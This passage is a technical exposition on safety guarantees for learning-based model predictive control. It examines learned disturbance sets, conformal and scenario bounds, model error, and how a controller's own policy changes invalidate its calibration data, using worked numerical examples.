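| The controller knows the true state | Each plan starts with zero deviation | Sensor specifications, which usually give an error bound instead |
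| The first planning problem has a solution | The argument has a starting point | Solve the problem |
| A − BK is stable | Old residuals fade, so the tightening stays bounded | Compute the eigenvalues |
| The terminal set is robustly invariant and respects the limits | The old plan can always gain one more step | Compute it from W, K and the model |
| The model, K and W stay fixed | The margin left by the old plan is what the new one needs | Freeze them, or test feasibility before each update |

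The first row contains nearly all the uncertainty about the plant. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the plant can even be nonlinear, as long as W contains the residual for every permitted state and action. Model error is therefore another way the first assumption can be false.

### Exploring inside the same constraints

A learning controller sometimes has to try actions that look worse than its current best to find out whether they are better. The simplest method is to add random noise to the planned action, but this invalidates the guarantee. If the scalar system is at 0.6 and the planned action is 0.3, noise of 0.2 raises the predicted state to 1.1, which is over the limit even without a disturbance.

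Zanon and Gros put the randomness in the cost instead. They draw a random vector q and solve the planning problem again with the same constraints and an extra cost term, either ρ‖u₀ − q‖, which pulls the first action u₀ towards q, or q⊤u₀, which pushes it in a random direction. In the example, if q is 0.5 and the weight ρ is large, the controller applies 0.3, the nearest action from which it can still guarantee safety. The proof of recursive feasibility does not depend on the cost, so it also covers exploratory steps.

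Wabersich and Zeilinger use nearly the same optimization as a filter for another controller, such as a neural network or a human operator. The filter minimizes only the distance between the proposed action and the one applied, so it leaves a proposal that passes the test unchanged.

Exploring this way skews the sample. Near a limit, the constraints cut off exploratory actions on one side, so the average exploratory action differs from the planned one. Gros and Zanon show that this distorts the estimates used by actor-critic methods, and they develop corrections. In his 2025 lectures, Gros remarks that the bias seems small in practice. The distortion affects how well the controller learns, but not its safety.

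### A probability bound without a number

Everything so far assumes that W misses nothing. The second theorem of Zanon and Gros is meant to cover the possibility that it does miss something. For a given true system, let χ be the probability that the next state falls outside the predicted set, taken at the worst state and action. If χ = 0, W misses nothing. Since nobody knows the true system, they treat χ as uncertain and define

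η = P[χ = 0 | data],

the probability, given the data, that W misses nothing. According to the theorem, the probability that the system ever violates a limit is at most 1 − η.

The theorem gives no value for η, though the guarantee would be strong if η were 0.99. Zanon and Gros say that η is difficult to compute in general, and that without further assumptions no data can show it to equal one. They call a policy "η-safe" if it respects the limits along every path that the predicted sets allow. That condition does not include η, so calling a policy η-safe does not specify a value either. *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* fairly describes the controller as safe with respect to the estimated set, but safe in reality only with some probability below one.

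Calculating η requires a prior, meaning a probability for each possible system before any data arrive. Suppose an engineer knows that the residual is spread evenly between −r and r, where r is either 0.1 or 0.12, and chooses a W that allows residuals of up to 0.1 in either direction. Each residual inside W is 5/6 as likely if r is 0.12 as it is if r is 0.1. If the engineer starts with even odds, 20 such residuals raise η to about 0.97. If the engineer starts out 90% sure that r is 0.12, the same 20 residuals raise η to only about 0.81. An engineer who believes that the residuals are normally distributed, and so unbounded, must set η to zero whatever the data.

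This last case also shows how strict the condition χ = 0 is. A W that misses one residual in a million fails it, just like a W that misses half of them. This strictness is somewhat reasonable because the theorem covers all future time, and a controller that takes ten steps a second would meet a one-in-a-million residual about once a day.

### The step from W to the residual hull

As worded, the theorem assumes that all new residuals lie in the residual hull. Coverage cannot fail under that assumption, so the probability of a violation is zero and needs no bound. But the proof allows for residuals outside the hull, so it makes sense to read the theorem without the assumption.

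The next step in the proof is that the probability of ever seeing a residual outside the hull is at most 1 − η. But η applies to W, and the hull is usually smaller than W. Suppose the residuals are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and W is exactly that interval, so η = 1 for anyone who knows this. If the first three residuals are −0.05, 0.02 and 0.06, the hull runs from −0.05 to 0.06, and the next residual has a 45% chance of falling outside it, although the bound 1 − η is zero.

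The conclusion appears to still hold if W replaces the hull. If χ = 0, each residual has zero probability of falling outside W, so the probability that any residual in the infinite sequence does so is also zero. Overall, the probability of ever seeing a residual outside W is therefore at most 1 − η. The controller computes its tightening from W, so a violation requires such a residual and also has probability at most 1 − η.

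This repair works if W stays fixed, but Zanon and Gros let reinforcement learning move its facets. An update may pull a facet inwards as long as W still contains the data, so the new W may miss residuals that the old one covered. The hull is the one set that every later W must contain, which may be why they used it. But defining η for the hull would usually make the bound uninformative. If the disturbance has a continuous distribution, the hull of a finite sample almost never covers the whole support, so η would be zero. A bound that holds throughout learning would need a set larger than the hull that W must always contain, and the paper has no such set.

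Even the repaired bound can be very loose, because a residual can fall outside W without causing a violation. Suppose that, in the scalar system, W allows errors of up to 0.1 and the true residuals are spread evenly between −0.12 and 0.12. One residual in six then falls outside W. Anyone who knew this would set η to zero, and the theorem would then bound the probability of a violation only by one. But if the controller holds the state near zero with the feedback a = −0.5s, the deviation never exceeds 0.24, well below the system's limit of 1.

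If the cheapest operating point is at the limit, the same W performs much worse, because the controller plans for 0.9 at every step and every residual above 0.1 takes the state past 1. The system then violates its limit about once in twelve steps. The evaporator is a plant of this kind.

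## What a finite sample proves about the next residual

To quantify the risk of a coverage failure, an engineer has to assume something about how the residuals arise. The most convenient assumption is that they are independent draws from one distribution, but model error can invalidate it. The guarantees in this section all rely on some form of this assumption, so they describe the favourable case.

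### What no finite record can establish

Even in this case, data alone cannot make coverage certain, which Zanon and Gros call a fundamental limitation. A thousand residuals between −0.05 and 0.05 could come from a distribution that produces an error of 5 once in a million steps. This limitation affects every controller with a learned set. Zanon and Gros suggest that some measure of the fitted set's reliability could support stronger guarantees, but they leave this to future work.

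Bujarbaruah, Shetty and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robustness with Bounded Failure*, argue that data alone cannot even bound the probability of missing the next residual. Their example has four samples, −1, 0.5, 1 and −0.2, so the hull runs from −1 to 1. The aim is a set that misses at most 10% of new samples. They compare two densities:

| Density | Height between −1 and 1 | Height farther out | Support ends at | Scaling of the hull that brings the miss rate to 10% |
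|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.4 | 0.1 | ±2 | 1.5 |
| Wide | 0.4 | 0.01 | ±11 | 6 |

Both densities put 80% of their probability between −1 and 1. They are identical there, so the four samples are equally likely under either, and no calculation from the samples can show whether a scaling of 1.5 is enough.

A long record of samples limits how much probability can lie outside its range, although it cannot show how far out that probability lies. In the example, four draws from either density all land between −1 and 1 with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. For 400 draws, this probability is below 10⁻³⁸. The example therefore depends on having so few samples, and it does not support the broader conclusion of Bujarbaruah and colleagues that a set built from samples cannot come with any bound on its failure probability without an assumption about the distribution.

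### Ranking the next residual among the recorded ones

Suppose the engineer chooses F facet directions before seeing any data and then places each facet at the largest observed value of Mᵢw. Now consider the n recorded residuals together with the next one. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same n + 1 values is equally likely. The next residual falls beyond facet i only if it has the largest value of Mᵢw among all n + 1. Each of them is equally likely to have the largest value, so the probability is at most 1/(n + 1). Adding this up over the facets gives

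P(the next residual lies outside W) ≤ F/(n + 1).

For a box in the plane, F is 4, so 399 residuals give a bound of 4/400, or 1%. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which can be unbounded. If the residuals are normally distributed, Zanon and Gros's η is zero, but the next residual still falls outside the box with probability at most 1%.

Fixing more in advance reduces the data required. If the engineer fixes the whole shape of W and lets the data determine only its scale, each residual has a single score, the scale at which W would just reach it. The bound is then 1/(n + 1) for any number of facets, so 99 residuals are enough for 1%, but the fit is looser when the cloud of residuals has a different shape. In the four-sample example, an interval that extends to the largest observed magnitude on both sides of zero misses the next sample with a probability of at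 most one in five, whichever density is true. Nine samples would meet the 10% target.

This ranking of scores is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that many recent controllers use.

### The miss rate of the full hull

The residual hull has no fixed number of facets, but a similar argument applies to its vertices. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) traces the result to Bradley Efron in 1965. Take n + 1 residuals and leave one out. It lies outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a vertex of the hull of all n + 1. Each residual is equally likely to be the one left out, so

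P(the next residual lies outside the hull of the first n) = E[Vₙ₊₁]/(n + 1),

where Vₙ₊₁ is the number of vertices of the hull of n + 1 residuals.

The hull is the tightest admissible set, so it is the most likely to miss the next residual. In the two-state test of Zanon and Gros, the hull had 28 vertices. If that is the average for hulls of 1,000 residuals, the next residual has a 2.8% chance of falling outside the hull of the first 999. It would have at most a 0.4% chance of falling outside a box with fixed directions.

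How quickly the hull improves depends on the shape of the support. According to *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011), the expected number of vertices grows no faster than log n for points spread evenly over a polygon with a fixed number of sides, and no faster than n^(1/3) for points spread evenly over a disk. By Efron's identity, the miss rate is then at most of order (log n)/n for the polygon and n^(−2/3) for the disk. For the disk, a thousand times as much data reduces this bound to about a hundredth of its value.

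Some distributions are much worse for the hull. *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* (2017) points out that the number of vertices can be arbitrarily large if the density is unbounded. In the extreme case, all the residuals lie on a circle. Every residual is then a vertex, and the hull misses the next one with certainty, however long the record. A box around the same residuals still misses the next one with probability at most 4/(n + 1). After a long record, the hull would miss by only a tiny distance, but each miss still invalidates the guarantee.

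If the residuals are independent draws from one distribution, Efron's identity also bounds the risk at the next step for Zanon and Gros's controller, though they do not mention this. Their W must contain the hull, so the next residual is no more likely to fall outside W than outside the hull, however reinforcement learning has changed W's facets.

### When the data also choose the facets

The simpler bound of F/(n + 1) does not apply to their W, because they may learn both M and m from the same data. The ranking argument treats all n + 1 residuals alike, which is valid only if the facet directions do not depend on the order of the residuals. When the first n residuals determine the directions, the facets fit those n unusually well, and the next residual is more likely to fall outside W.

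If residuals are drawn independently and uniformly from a square, the hull of the first three is a triangle. F is then 3, and the formula would give a probability of at most 3/4 that the next residual falls outside the hull. But the triangle covers only 11/144 of the square on average, so the actual probability is 133/144, or 92%. The bound of 3/4 would have been correct if the engineer had chosen the three directions before seeing the residuals.

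The engineer can solve this problem by splitting the data, choosing the directions from one part and setting the offsets from the other, as Chen and colleagues do for budget decisions. The directions then don't depend on the second part, so the bound applies with n counting only the samples in that part. The engineer may then move facets outwards to include the first part, since enlarging W cannot raise the miss rate. Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, requires the same separation for the model, the feedback gain and every tuning choice that affects the set. A controller that keeps adjusting M while it runs would need fresh data after every adjustment, which is a serious obstacle for Zanon and Gros's method.

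### An average over datasets and the dataset in hand

The 1% bound for a box and 399 residuals is an average over the randomness in both the next residual and the record itself. An engineer has only one record, and it may be an unlucky one. In their example, Bujarbaruah and colleagues take a single record as given and consider which distributions could have produced it. The ranking argument instead bounds how often the whole procedure fails when it is repeated with new data each time. The two analyses address different questions, and both are correct.

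Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* that a guarantee conditional on the particular calibration data cannot be obtained without further assumptions. One can instead guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ over datasets, that the fitted set misses a new residual with probability at most ε. Statisticians call this a probably approximately correct guarantee.

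Calafiore shows how the miss rate varies between datasets for whole error trajectories, and the same argument works for single residuals. If exactly s of the n residuals determine the set, its miss rate follows a beta distribution with parameters s and n − s + 1, whose mean is s/(n + 1). For a polytope with F fixed directions, at most F residuals determine the offsets, one for each facet, so s = F gives an upper bound. The mean then agrees with the ranking argument. For F = 4 and n = 399, the mean is 1%, and at least 95% of datasets give a miss rate below about 1.9%. The remaining datasets, at most 5%, may give worse sets, and the engineer cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

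For the four samples in the example, the symmetric interval from −1 to 1 has s = 1. Its miss rate is at most 20% on average, but the bound that holds with 95% confidence is 53%. Reducing the 95% confidence bound to 10% takes 29 samples, while reducing the bound on the average to 10% takes nine. These guarantees require no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but they are weak with only four samples.

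The hull is harder to treat this way because its number of vertices is random. Calafiore warns against counting the residuals that happen to determine the set and putting that number into the beta formula. The engineer must either fix the number before calibration or use an upper bound that holds for every dataset.

Efron's identity concerns averages, but *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) shows that the share of vertices in a single sample also estimates the miss rate of that sample's hull. In d dimensions, the mean squared error is at most (6d + 7)/n for any distribution. In the paper's example, 100 random points in a rectangle of area 8 have a hull with 15 vertices and an area of 7.266, so the estimated miss rate is 15% and the true one is 9.2%.

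This estimate adds almost no computation or storage, since Zanon and Gros's controller already stores the vertices and needs only a count of all the residuals seen so far. But it is a weak certificate, because for 1,000 residuals in the plane the formula allows a typical error of up to 14 percentage points, which is too large to be useful when the estimate is 2.8%. The errors in the paper's simulations are well below this bound.

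Calafiore also describes a fallback for sets with a variable number of determining samples. When the set contains all n samples and b of them determine it, the bound on the miss rate is

(32/n)(2b + ln(4e/β)),

with confidence 1 − β, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. For 1,000 residuals, 28 vertices and 95% confidence, this comes to more than one, so it says nothing. With 100,000 residuals and 60 vertices it gives 4%, although the vertex share would be only 0.06%. The hull may well be much safer than the bound suggests, but proving it for a particular dataset takes far more data than estimating it.

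### The scenario bound

Gao and colleagues fit their polytope with a linear program that has n_x + n_v + 1 unknowns, where n_x is the dimension of the state and n_v is the number of facets. They take their guarantee from scenario optimization, which studies how well a solution computed from sampled constraints satisfies constraints outside the sample. Only a few constraints determine the solution, typically no more than the number of unknowns. Adding a new residual therefore rarely changes the set, so the set usually contained it already.

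Their condition on the number of initial residuals is

n ≥ (1/ε) · (e/(e − 1)) · (n_x + n_v + ln(1/δ)).

If it holds, then with confidence 1 − δ the learned set misses a new disturbance with probability at most ε. For a two-dimensional state, six facets and δ = 0.05, the last bracket is 2 + 6 + 3.0 = 11.0. Multiplying by e/(e − 1), about 1.58, gives 17.4. Dividing that by the number of residuals gives ε, which is 0.174 for 100 residuals, 0.0174 for 1,000 and 0.0017 for 10,000.

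Collecting ten times as much data thus reduces the bound by a factor of ten. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only 4.6 to the bracket and requires about 40% more residuals. Increasing the number of facets from six to 30 has a larger effect, requiring about three times as many residuals for the same ε and δ.

The formula is convenient but loose for this set. The set contains the polytope with the same fixed directions and each facet at the largest observed value, so the next residual is no more likely to fall outside the set than outside that polytope. For 100 residuals, the beta distribution with s = 6 bounds this probability at 5.9% on average, and at about 10.2% with 95% confidence, compared with 17.4% from the formula.

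### From one step to a lifetime

So far, each ε is the risk at a single step. If a fixed set misses each residual with probability ε, the probability that it misses at least one of the next T is

1 − (1 − ε)^T.

For ε = 0.0017 and T = 1,000, this is 82%. A controller that takes ten steps a second completes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. The recursive feasibility result of Gao and colleagues has the same limitation. If the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, but the result does not guarantee this probability over a whole mission.

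The true ε may be well below its bound, so it is worth applying the ranking argument to all T future residuals at once. A polytope with F fixed directions contains all of them if the residuals that are most extreme in those directions, out of all n + T, belong to the recorded ones. The probability of this is at least

[n(n − 1)…(n − F + 1)] / [(n + T)(n + T − 1)…(n + T − F + 1)].

For a box with four facets, the bounds are as follows:

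| Recorded residuals | Average risk at the next step, at most | Risk at the next step with 95% confidence, at most | Average risk of at least one miss in 1,000 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 | 1% | 1.9% | 99% |
| 3,999 | 0.1% | 0.19% | 59% |
| 39,999 | 0.01% | 0.019% | 9.4% |
| 399,999 | 0.001% | 0.0019% | 1.0% |

To keep the average risk over a mission below 5%, an engineer needs about 78 recorded residuals for every future step. At a constant sampling rate, one day of operation requires eleven weeks of data. These figures are for a fixed set, but Zanon and Gros's controller enlarges W after every failure. The 5% limit also applies to coverage failures, not violations.

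### Covering the whole support

A guarantee for unlimited time requires W to contain the entire support. Bujarbaruah and colleagues obtain one by assuming that the distribution belongs to a known family with a few unknown parameters. Their confidence support is a set computed from the data that contains the entire support with probability at least 1 − α over datasets.

Their simplest case is uniform noise. Each component q of the residual is spread evenly between −θ_q and θ_q, where θ_q is unknown. Let w̄_q be the largest magnitude observed in n samples. It is below cθ_q only if all n samples are, which has probability cⁿ. Setting this equal to α/d, where d is the number of components, gives c = (α/d)^(1/n). The interval for component q therefore has half-width

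w̄_q / (α/d)^(1/n),

and the total risk over all d components is at most α. In two dimensions with α = 0.05, the engineer has to enlarge the observed range by a factor of 1.20 after 20 samples but only 1.02 after 200. If the largest observed magnitude is 0.05, the half-width is 0.060 in the first case and 0.051 in the second.

Bujarbaruah and colleagues claim only that each new residual falls outside this set with probability at most α. Their proof supports a much stronger conclusion, because it shows that the set fails to contain the support with probability at most α. If the set does contain the support, every future residual falls inside it. So as long as the set stays fixed, the probability that even one future residual falls outside it is at most α. This is close to what Zanon and Gros wanted from η, except that α describes how often the procedure fails over many datasets, while η is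 a probability given one dataset.

The guarantee depends heavily on the assumed family of distributions. Uniform noise is as likely to fall near its limits as anywhere else, so a moderate number of samples is enough to show where they are. This is not true of the wide density from the four-sample example. With 20 samples in one dimension, the uniform formula enlarges the observed range by a factor of 1.16. The enlarged range covers that density's support, ±11, only if at least one sample has a magnitude above 9.47, which happens in 46% of datasets. An engineer who wrongly assumed uniform noise would therefore report 95% confidence in a set that covers the support less than half the time.

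When the noise is uniform but not symmetric about zero, there is no closed formula, so the calculation must be numerical. Bujarbaruah and colleagues also treat a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations. They estimate its mean and spread by resampling the data, so the confidence level is approximate. If the components depend on one another, their method still gives a valid box, but the box does not shrink to the true support as data accumulate.

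### Certifying whole trajectories

Another way to control the risk of a mission is to treat the whole mission as one sample. Vogel and colleagues collect disturbance sequences as long as the mission and use the tube's error equation to turn each one into an error trajectory. They divide the deviation at each step by the typical spread at that step, and the largest result is the trajectory's score. They estimate the spread from 250 trajectories and rank the scores of another 500. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. A new trajectory's score stays within this threshold with probability at least 90%, by the ranking argument used above for single residuals.

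The allowed risk of 10% now covers all 100 steps of the mission. Bounding each step separately would allow a risk of only 0.1% per step, and any finite bound at that level requires at least 999 trajectories. With one score per trajectory, nine trajectories are enough for a finite bound. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls adding up the risks of the steps naive and also uses one score for the whole trajectory, with a weight for each step. Using one score per trajectory also allows the disturbances within a trajectory to depend on one another, as long as the trajectories are independent.

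Such a tube can also be narrower than one built from W, which adds up the worst cases of all the steps even though independent residuals rarely all reach their worst together. Scoring whole trajectories accounts for how the errors combine, but it needs much more data. Vogel and colleagues' 750 trajectories of 120 steps (the mission plus one planning horizon) contain 90,000 disturbances. If the residuals are independent, a fixed-direction box with four facets needs only about 3,750 residuals to reach the same average risk of 10% over 100 steps.

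Vogel and colleagues also give up some feedback. Their controller starts each plan at the state predicted by the previous plan instead of the measured state, and the measurement influences the plan only through the cost function. The errors in operation therefore follow the same distribution as those in the calibration data, and the planning problem remains feasible whatever the disturbances are. But the guarantee lasts only until the end of the mission, and up to one mission in ten may leave the tube. In their simulation, the tube contained 92.3% of new error trajectories.

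Calafiore keeps the usual practice of replanning from the measured state. The old plan, corrected for the latest error, must then still fit the limits at the next step, so Calafiore widens the calibrated tube where necessary. In the numerical example, the calibration uses 2,500 trajectories of 15 steps and discards the 100 with the largest scores. There are then 101 determining trajectories, and with 95% confidence the risk of leaving the tube over one planning horizon is at most 4.71%.

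That figure applies to one plan. Over T plans, Calafiore's bound is T times as large, so it exceeds 100% at the 22nd plan. The closed-loop test in the same paper had no violations, but it runs for 35 plans, so the certificate does not cover a complete run.

Whether the ranking argument applies can depend on how the controller chooses its plan. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) calibrates a tube for a planner that uses a learned model to compare many candidate action sequences. The guarantee holds on average for a trajectory that is exchangeable with the calibration data, but not for all the candidates at once. A planner that picks the most promising candidate may favour one for which the model is too optimistic, so applying the guarantee to the chosen plan requires an extra assumption. Vogel and colleagues avoid this problem, as does Calafiore, because the error in their linear systems does not depend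 on the plan. The closed-loop theorem in *When Environments Shift* (2026) has a different gap, because it assumes that the planning problem has a solution at every step without proving recursive feasibility.

For operation without a time limit, Calafiore recommends adding a robust backup controller. Each plan must keep the next state within a set from which the backup can maintain safety indefinitely, and the backup takes over if an error leaves the calibrated tube. Safety then depends on the backup, and the data-based tube affects only performance. But designing the backup requires a set that contains every possible disturbance. Calafiore acknowledges that if this set also comes from data, the guarantee is again only probabilistic. A permanent guarantee therefore needs a bound from another source, such as the physical limits of a valve or motor.

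## What happens when the model is wrong

Robust MPC keeps its guarantee under a wrong model if W covers the largest residual in the whole operating region. The system then stays within its limits, but the controller is more conservative. Obtaining such a W from observed transitions is difficult because a wrong model's residual depends on the system's state and the control input, so a finite-sample bound for one region may not hold in another.

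### A cubic term that the model omits

Suppose that the true system is

s₊ = 0.9s + 0.1s³ + a + d,

where d is a random disturbance spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, and s must stay between −1 and 1. The nominal model omits the cubic term and predicts 0.9s + a. The residual is therefore w = 0.1s³ + d, and its range shifts with the state:

| State s | Model error 0.1s³ | Range of the residual |
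|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.0125 | −0.0375 to 0.0625 |
| 0.9375 | 0.0824 | 0.0324 to 0.1324 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

An engineer records an unlimited number of transitions with s between −0.5 and 0.5. The residuals fill the interval from −0.0625 to 0.0625. The engineer takes this interval as W, so W is exactly the support of the residuals in the sampled region.

The controller applies a = r − 0.9s, which makes r the predicted next state. This feedback cancels the whole deviation at every step, so the tube never becomes wider than W. The upper limit requires r + 0.0625 ≤ 1, so the controller allows targets up to r = 0.9375. Every assumption an engineer can check in the robust proof holds: the feedback is stable, a terminal set exists, and the first planning problem has a solution.

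Now let the cheapest operating point be at the upper limit, so that the controller chooses r = 0.9375. If the system starts at 0.5, the next state is 0.9375 + 0.0125 + d, which is at most 1. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the system has left the region of the data. From s = 0.9375, the next state is

0.9375 + 0.0824 + d = 1.0199 + d.

This exceeds 1 unless d is below −0.0199, so the system breaks its limit with a probability of about 70%.

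The ranking argument does not reveal the error at s = 0.9375, because its bound applies only to the sampled region, |s| ≤ 0.5. With a million independent residuals from that region, the probability that another one from there falls outside W is at most two in a million. More data from the same region would not help, because W already equals the support of the residuals there.

The controller needs a bound of 0.15, the largest residual for |s| ≤ 1. It then allows targets up to 0.85, so from any permitted state the next state is at most 0.85 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1. If the state starts within its limits, the residual lies in W and the next state is also within the limits, so W does not have to cover residuals at states outside them. No bounded set could cover all of those residuals, because the cubic term grows without bound.

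The caution reduces performance only slightly in this case. With a target of 0.85, the model error pushes the state up to an average of about 0.93, while a controller that knew the cubic term could hold an average of 0.95. The linear model is therefore good enough for safe and fairly efficient control, as long as W is right.

Zanon and Gros assume that their data are informative enough to recover the support exactly, in the limit of infinite data, for the policy in use. They leave others to justify this assumption. In the cubic example, the data recover the support for a policy that stays within |s| ≤ 0.5, but the assumption fails once the controller uses that support to choose a different policy.

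Enlarging W after the first failure may not prevent further violations. Suppose d happens to be zero at every step and the controller expands its bound to match any residual that exceeds it. Starting from s = 0.9375, the next three states are 1.020, 1.024 and 1.001, which all violate the limit. By then the bound has grown to 0.107, and the state settles just below the limit. The bound is still less than 0.15, so a positive disturbance can soon cause another violation.

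Residuals can also vary with the state when the true system is linear. If its coefficient on the state s is 0.9 and the fixed model uses 0.8, the residual contains an extra 0.1s. Zanon and Gros's formula for a change of model shows that an error in B similarly makes the residual vary with the action. Data recorded with small actions may therefore understate the residuals that a controller taking larger actions will produce.

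### How the controller changes its own data

The failure in the cubic example comes from a feedback loop. A small W lets the controller operate the system closer to its limits than a large W would, in states where the system has rarely or never been and the residuals are larger. The evidence for a small W therefore becomes less relevant as soon as the controller uses that W.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues call this a circular dependence in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). They study controllers based on a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. The controller limits how fast this function may fall, allowing for model errors up to a margin r. Conformal prediction sets r by ranking recorded trajectories by their largest model error.

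In their counterexample, the state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at a rate equal to the action u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. The calibration data come from a constant action of −u₀, which raises x and is always safe. With u₀ = 0.1, trajectories lasting one unit of time and an allowed risk of 10%, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 0.31. At x = 0, the robust controller must then apply an action of at least 0.31, which the model predicts will move x away from the boundary but which actually drives x below zero. The model error there is at least 0.62, twice the margin.

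This example is extreme because the model gets the direction of the action's effect wrong. But only the policy changed between calibration and use. The environment stayed the same and had no random disturbances.

Similar loops arise when other agents react to a controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) considers a robot whose safety radius affects how the agents around it behave, so changing the radius invalidates the data used to choose it. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), calibration starts with a predictive controller without constraint tightening and fits a tightening to the resulting data. Adding this tightening changes the controller, and the other agents respond. The aim is to find a tightening that remains correct for the data generated when the controller uses it.

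One way to look for such a tightening is to collect new data after each change and refit the bound. In the cubic example, the only self-consistent bound is 0.15, and repeated fitting converges to it, but the bound alternates between too small and too large along the way. The table compares this with a more careful update, which adds an allowance for the effect of the next change in policy. Both start from data with states up to 0.5, collected with a target of 0.4375, and have unlimited data in every round.

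| Round | Refitting only: target | Refitting only: highest state | With an allowance: target | With an allowance: highest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.938 | 1.133 | 0.788 | 0.914 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.848 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.868 | 1.026 | 0.850 | just below 1 |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.989 | 0.850 | just below 1 |

Refitting alone breaks the limit in every odd round. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this weakness in an earlier iterative calibration scheme, which has a proof of convergence under certain conditions but no proof of coverage after each update. The paper also notes that some adaptive methods control only the long-run average miss rate. That average can stay low even when failures cluster just after a policy change.

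The cubic term changes by at most 0.3 per unit of state when |s| ≤ 1. A small increase in the target therefore raises the highest state by at most 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 times that increase, and the largest residual by at most 0.43 times. In round 1, the target rises by 0.35, so the controller adds an allowance of 0.15 to the old bound of 0.0625. The new bound of 0.2125 permits exactly the new target of 0.7875. In later rounds, the data come from states closer to the limit and the required allowance shrinks.

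Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues apply the same principle to whole trajectories. They calibrate the margin under the current policy, bound how far trajectories can move when the policy changes, and convert this into a bound on the increase in model error. The new margin must cover the calibrated error plus this second bound. Safety then holds with the chosen probability in each episode, even though the policy changes between episodes. The method removes the circularity only if we know from another source how strongly the trajectories and the model error can respond. In the cubic example, this is the slope of 0.3, which the first dataset cannot supply.

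### Residuals computed from noisy measurements

So far, the controller has measured the state exactly. If a sensor reads s + v instead of s, where v is the measurement error, the computed residual becomes

w + v₊ − Av,

where v₊ is the measurement error at the next step. Two sensor errors now contaminate each residual, and one of them passes through the system matrix A.

Wang and Angeli (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data*, analyse the case in which the true system is linear and sensor error is the only disturbance. The computed residual can still leave the set V that contains the sensor errors. They show that it lies in (1 + γ)V, where γ is large enough for γV to contain −Av for every v in V. In the two-state test of Zanon and Gros, sensor errors of up to 0.02 in position and velocity give γ = 1.1, so the residual set must allow residuals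 of up to 0.042 in each component.

The true A is unknown, so Wang and Angeli also need an upper bound on γ. They describe a procedure for certifying this bound from the data, but the engineer must supply V. The derivation also assumes linearity. If the model omits a nonlinear term, the resulting error adds to the sensor noise.

Measurement noise can make a learned W too large or too small, depending on how the noise behaves over time. For example, the linear system s₊ = 0.9s + a + w might have true disturbances of up to 0.05 and sensor errors of up to 0.02. If the sensor errors are independent from step to step, then with enough data the computed residuals range up to 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.018 = 0.088, which makes W larger than necessary. The controller lowers its target from 0.95 to 0.912, and the true state never exceeds 0.98.

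A constant sensor error has the opposite effect. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.05 too low. The two errors in the residual almost cancel, so the residual shifts by only −0.05 + 0.045 = −0.005. The largest computed residual is 0.045, and the controller chooses a target of 0.955. The measured state stays at or below 1, as the proof requires, but the true state is 0.05 higher and exceeds the limit about half the time. For the position in the two-state test, a constant error cancels completely, so it cannot be detected from any number of residuals. The engineer has to check the sensor against another instrument or tighten the limits by the sensor's specified error.

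### Bounding how fast the error can change

To extrapolate, an engineer needs an assumption that connects residuals at different states. A common choice is a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how fast a function can change. If the model error is g(s), the bound requires |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L|s − s′| for any two permitted states s and s′.

In the cubic example, g(s) = 0.1s³ has a slope of at most 0.3 when |s| ≤ 1. The data support a bound of 0.0625 at s = 0.5, so the residual at s = 1 is at most

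0.0625 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2125,

provided that the disturbance d has the same range at every state. This is safe but cautious, since 0.15 would be enough. The outcome depends heavily on where L comes from:

| Assumed slope L | Bound at s = 1 | Highest target | Result in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as with a fixed W | 0.0625 | 0.9375 | Violations at most steps near the limit |
| 0.075, the steepest slope for \|s\| ≤ 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Violations at about half the steps |
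| 0.3, the true maximum | 0.2125 | 0.7875 | State stays below 0.914 |

Estimating L from the recorded data repeats the original mistake, because the steepest slope lies outside the region the data cover. The bound must come from another source, such as the physics of the plant.

Applying the worst bound everywhere is also wasteful. A state-dependent set uses a small W where there are data and a larger one farther away. With L = 0.3, the controller could still choose a target as high as 0.9375 from s = 0.5, but only 0.8175 from s = 0.9, where the bound is 0.1825. The next state from s = 0.9 is then at most 0.94.

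In *A Semi-Definite Programming Approach to Robust Adaptive MPC under State Dependent Uncertainty*, Bujarbaruah, Nair and Borrelli (2019) build such sets for a system with known A and B and an unmodelled term that depends only on the state. Each recorded residual bounds the residual at every other state, more loosely at greater distances, and the controller intersects these bounds. For example, if L = 0.3 and there is no disturbance d, a residual of 0.0125 at s = 0.5 confines the residual at s = 1 to the range from −0.1375 to 0.1625. Another residual of 0.0512 at s = 0.8 narrows that range to −0.0088 to 0.1112, which contains the true value of 0.1.

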